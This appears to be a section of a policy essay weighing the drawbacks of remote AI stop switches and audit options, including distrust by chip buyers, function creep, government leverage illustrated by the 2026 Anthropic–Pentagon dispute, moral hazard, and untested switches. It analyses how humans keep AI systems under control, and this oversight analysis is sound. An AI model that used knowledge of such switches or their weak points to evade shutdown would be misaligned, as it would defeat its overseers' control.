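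Even a small fear of a shutdown can lower what a buyer will pay. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, and the buyer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a foreign government will shut it down for good. The buyer then expects to lose about 5 per cent of the chip's working life, worth roughly $1,500. The seller would have to cut the price by that much or lose the sale to a competitor whose chips have no switch, even if the government never uses it.

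Using an option once also changes how people see it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a later letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that recent displays of control by the government and Anthropic were leading many businesses and states to respond faster.

A public specification would let buyers test the switch and check that it does nothing else. A fail-open default would keep their chips running if the connection were lost or the issuer went bankrupt, and multi-party authorisation could give one of the keys to somebody they trust. These measures might satisfy a hospital in Canada but would hardly satisfy the Chinese government, which fears a remote stop that works as designed.

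Keeping only the audit option would reduce the objection but not remove it, because the objection in the Chinese notice covered tracking as well as shutdown. Records that stay with the owner are easier to accept, and almost nobody has reason to distrust a stop switch that only the owner can use.

### New uses for old powers

Function creep is the use of a system for purposes other than the one people accepted it for. American wiretap requirements spread from telephone lines to broadband, and British energy companies saw smart meters as a way to deal with unpaid bills.

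A system built for an emergency can quickly be put to other uses. Singapore introduced its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020 to find people exposed to COVID-19, and a minister promised that the data would serve no other purpose. In January 2021 the government told parliament that the police could already demand the data under ordinary criminal law, and it emerged that they had done so in a murder investigation. The next month parliament limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. Australia had already made it an offence in May 2020 to use data from its own app for other investigations.

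The danger is probably smaller than well-known cases like these suggest, because systems used only for their intended purpose don't make the news. For decades, British load-shedding relays have disconnected customers when the grid frequency falls to a set level, and have done nothing else. Each relay measures one number and opens one switch, so it would be hard to use for something like debt collection.

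A simple stop circuit is hard to misuse for spying, unlike updatable firmware, but it will respond to any valid order, even one given for a bad reason. A government could stop a chip over a trade dispute as easily as over a dangerous model, so the law has to limit which reasons are acceptable.

Lawmakers can give the legal power an expiry date, which forces them to reconsider it, but this is a limited safeguard. The U.S. Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The other two did not lapse until 2020. An expiry date is more useful if the government must also publish a log of every use and the reason for it, because lawmakers can then see whether the power is still being used for its original purpose.

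### Leverage over companies

A government that can stop a company's models may get what it wants by reminding the company of that power. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $959 million a week. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of a week-long shutdown, its expected loss is about $96 million in revenue, so it may prefer to accept a demand that costs less. If it accepts, the government doesn't need to issue an order, and a log of orders won't show the pressure.

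Some people fear this kind of pressure because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the military under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

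Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. The Pentagon did this without a kill switch, and gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its own systems. A stop order could take effect in minutes, so a switch would make similar threats faster to carry out and more frightening.

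The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic had a switch, and an internal memo warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. The district court found that Anthropic had no means of doing so. The company cannot access, alter or shut down a model that the military has deployed, and it cannot see what users ask. The military and its cloud providers also test every new version before using it. On 27 August the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

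An appeals court in Washington took a different view of a parallel designation, which Hegseth had made under a broader law. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic had told the court that it had no kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges answered that the Pentagon can't rely forever on models "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. On this reasoning, even a supplier with no switch has some power over customers who need its updates.

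The government's side has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* adds that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and that no state will let a private company control something as powerful as a nuclear weapon.

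But this argument supports the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, a right that Anthropic accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Anthropic had also offered to help the military switch. The appeals court accepted that excluding the company outright was quicker than examining every contractor's use of Claude, but that explains the ban better than it explains the earlier threats. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Noahpinion, took the threats as a message to every American company: "do business on our terms, or we will end your business".

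The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, pointed out that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request.

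The objection about leverage applies to any stop that officials can order, whether it sits in a chip or in a company's software. Clear rules would help limit that leverage. If an order needs a judge's signature and expires after a few days, an official acting alone can't credibly threaten a long shutdown. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written after the June withdrawal, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argued that the real problem was the lack of any rules on how to turn such a model off.

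A log of each use offers much less protection, because it would not record officials' threats to use the power. Lawmakers could require officials to record every conversation with a company in which they mention a possible order, and to give the records to an independent inspector. The power to audit gives officials less leverage than the power to stop a system, although the threat of a long investigation can also be persuasive.

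### Taking more risk because a switch exists

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when something limits the consequences. A developer that trusts its off switch might release a model earlier or spend less on monitoring. Critics of capture-ready power plants had a similar worry.

Research on road safety is mixed on whether people drive less carefully when they are better protected. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1975 that American car safety rules had saved the lives of people inside cars, but that drivers had responded by taking more risks, which killed more pedestrians and left the total number of deaths about the same. In a 1980s study of Munich taxis, those with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and were driven more aggressively. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that greater use of seat belts in American states reduced road deaths,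 with no significant sign of more careless driving.

An off switch is more like a seat belt than anti-lock brakes, because drivers feel the brakes working every day but notice the belt's benefit only in a crash. This is mildly reassuring, but none of these studies concerns AI. Drivers also risk their own lives, while much of the harm from a careless developer would fall on other people. A more direct test would compare developers' behavior before and after they install a switch, such as how much they spend on monitoring and how long they test each model.

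In the worked example, a small increase in carelessness would cancel the switch's benefit. Suppose an emergency does 1,000 units of damage if nobody responds, 600 if people improvise, and an average of 300 if they have the switch. With a 5 per cent chance of an emergency, the expected damage is 30 units without the switch and 15 with it. Building the switch and the risk of misuse add the equivalent of 12 units, for a total of 27. If confidence in the switch makes people careless enough to raise the chance of an emergency from 5 to 6 per cent, the total rises to 30, the same as without the switch.

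Any option that people trust can have this effect, including an audit, if a developer assumes that auditors will catch its mistakes later. Drills with published results would help, because a developer that has seen its switch fail is less likely to rely on it. Regulators could also ask developers to show that a model is safe enough to release even if the switch does not work.

### A switch that nobody tests

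Equipment that sits unused can break without anyone noticing. Engineers estimate this risk for standby equipment, such as backup generators, from how often it breaks and how often somebody tests it. If tests are frequent compared with breakdowns:

average chance that the switch is broken ≈ breakdowns per year × years between tests ÷ 2

We divide by two because a breakdown happens, on average, halfway between tests. Suppose a switch breaks once every five years on average, a test always reveals the fault, repairs are immediate, and each test interrupts the service for an hour.

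| Time between tests | Average chance that the switch is broken | Service lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.2% | 52 hours |
| 1 month | 0.8% | 12 hours |
| 3 months | 2.5% | 4 hours |
| 1 year | 9% | 1 hour |
| 5 years | 37% | 12 minutes |

An untested switch has a 63 per cent chance of being broken after five years. In the worked example, the switch works 70 per cent of the time, and the option is worth nothing if that figure falls below 64 per cent. If the 70 per cent applies only to a switch in good order, the true figure is about 63 per cent with yearly tests, which is just too low, and above 69 per cent with monthly tests.

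A switch that is tested enough is therefore not completely idle. Stopping the whole service for twelve hours of tests a year takes up only 0.14 per cent of the time, but it could lose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue about $68 million in sales. A data centre can avoid most of this loss by testing one hall at a time and moving its work to the others. Such tests don't reveal faults that appear only when everything stops, so an occasional full rehearsal is still worthwhile, preferably during planned maintenance.

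The people who would use the switch need practice too. During OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026, staff were unsure for a time whether to pause, and testing the switch alone would not have prepared them for that decision.

The designs that restrict owners least are also the most likely to fail unnoticed. Each renewal of a chip's operating licence partly tests the licensing system, and a fault soon becomes obvious because the chip stops. When a fail-open stop circuit breaks, the chip keeps running, and the owner may be content not to check for faults. Designers can reduce this problem by having the circuit respond to a signed test message without stopping the chip, much as engineers test a relay with a false frequency signal. Audit records are the easiest option to test, because an auditor can open a sample of files without interrupting anything.

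### When nobody is willing to press it

Some people doubt that governments would stop AI even if they had the tools to do it. Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that a pause requires each country to give up an advantage without knowing whether its rivals are doing the same. He thinks governments won't take that risk because they increasingly associate AI with survival. He adds that AI spreads despite attempts to restrict it. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones within a year.

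Amir would put the effort into rules that benefit each country whatever the others do. He suggests requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force, and setting up emergency communication between the major powers.

His argument is strongest against a lasting worldwide halt. It hardly applies to a company stopping its own agents or a government recalling a model from its own market, since neither needs a rival's consent. He is right that inspectors can't examine a model as they would a reactor, but they can count chips, measure power use and check training records, so they may still be able to detect cheating.

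Political will can also change. Carlsmith thinks it might shift dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and he warns that pessimism about rivals can be self-fulfilling. Opinion in the United States is already divided. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused. It would be a mistake to treat public opinion in 2026 as permanent, since support for a pause could grow or shrink.

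Still, the calculation should include the doubt about whether leaders would act. In the worked example, the option becomes worthless if there is a 20 per cent chance that, in a real emergency, they would neither use it nor improvise. Better hardware does not reduce that chance, but joint drills between governments might, because officials who have rehearsed a halt with their rivals would know more about whether those rivals would go through with it.

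### What "restricts nothing" can still mean

The claim that an unused option restricts nothing can be true if read narrowly. A fail-open stop circuit doesn't block or slow any work, and nobody needs permission to start a job. An engineer can check this by running the same program on chips with and without the circuit.

A working switch almost certainly changes how people behave, even if nobody uses it. A company that knows a regulator can stop its model may monitor the model more carefully, which most people would welcome. But the company may also stop criticising the regulator, which would be a bad outcome. The same switch can cause both reactions, and engineers cannot build one that causes only the first.

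Rules and design can change the balance, but every safeguard has a drawback.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public specification | Buyers' distrust, hidden extra functions | Shows people who want to evade the switch how it works |
| Expiry date on the legal power | Function creep, long-term leverage | The power may lapse shortly before an emergency |
| Drills | Decay, false confidence | Some interruption of service |
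| Log of every use | Function creep, arbitrary orders | Misses private threats |
| Fail-open default | Buyers' distrust, accidental shutdowns | An owner can block the order, and faults stay hidden |
| Audit option only | Most of the leverage and distrust | Cannot stop anything |

A more defensible version of the premise is that nobody loses the ability to do anything they could do before, and that the builders have disclosed the indirect effects and counted them as drawbacks. A company's own stop button easily meets this standard, and so do tamper-evident records that stay with their owner. A stop that a domestic regulator can order may meet it if a judge has to agree and the order soon expires. A switch that lets one government shut down another country's data centres does not meet it, even if the switch is never used, because the other country has to plan for its possible use.
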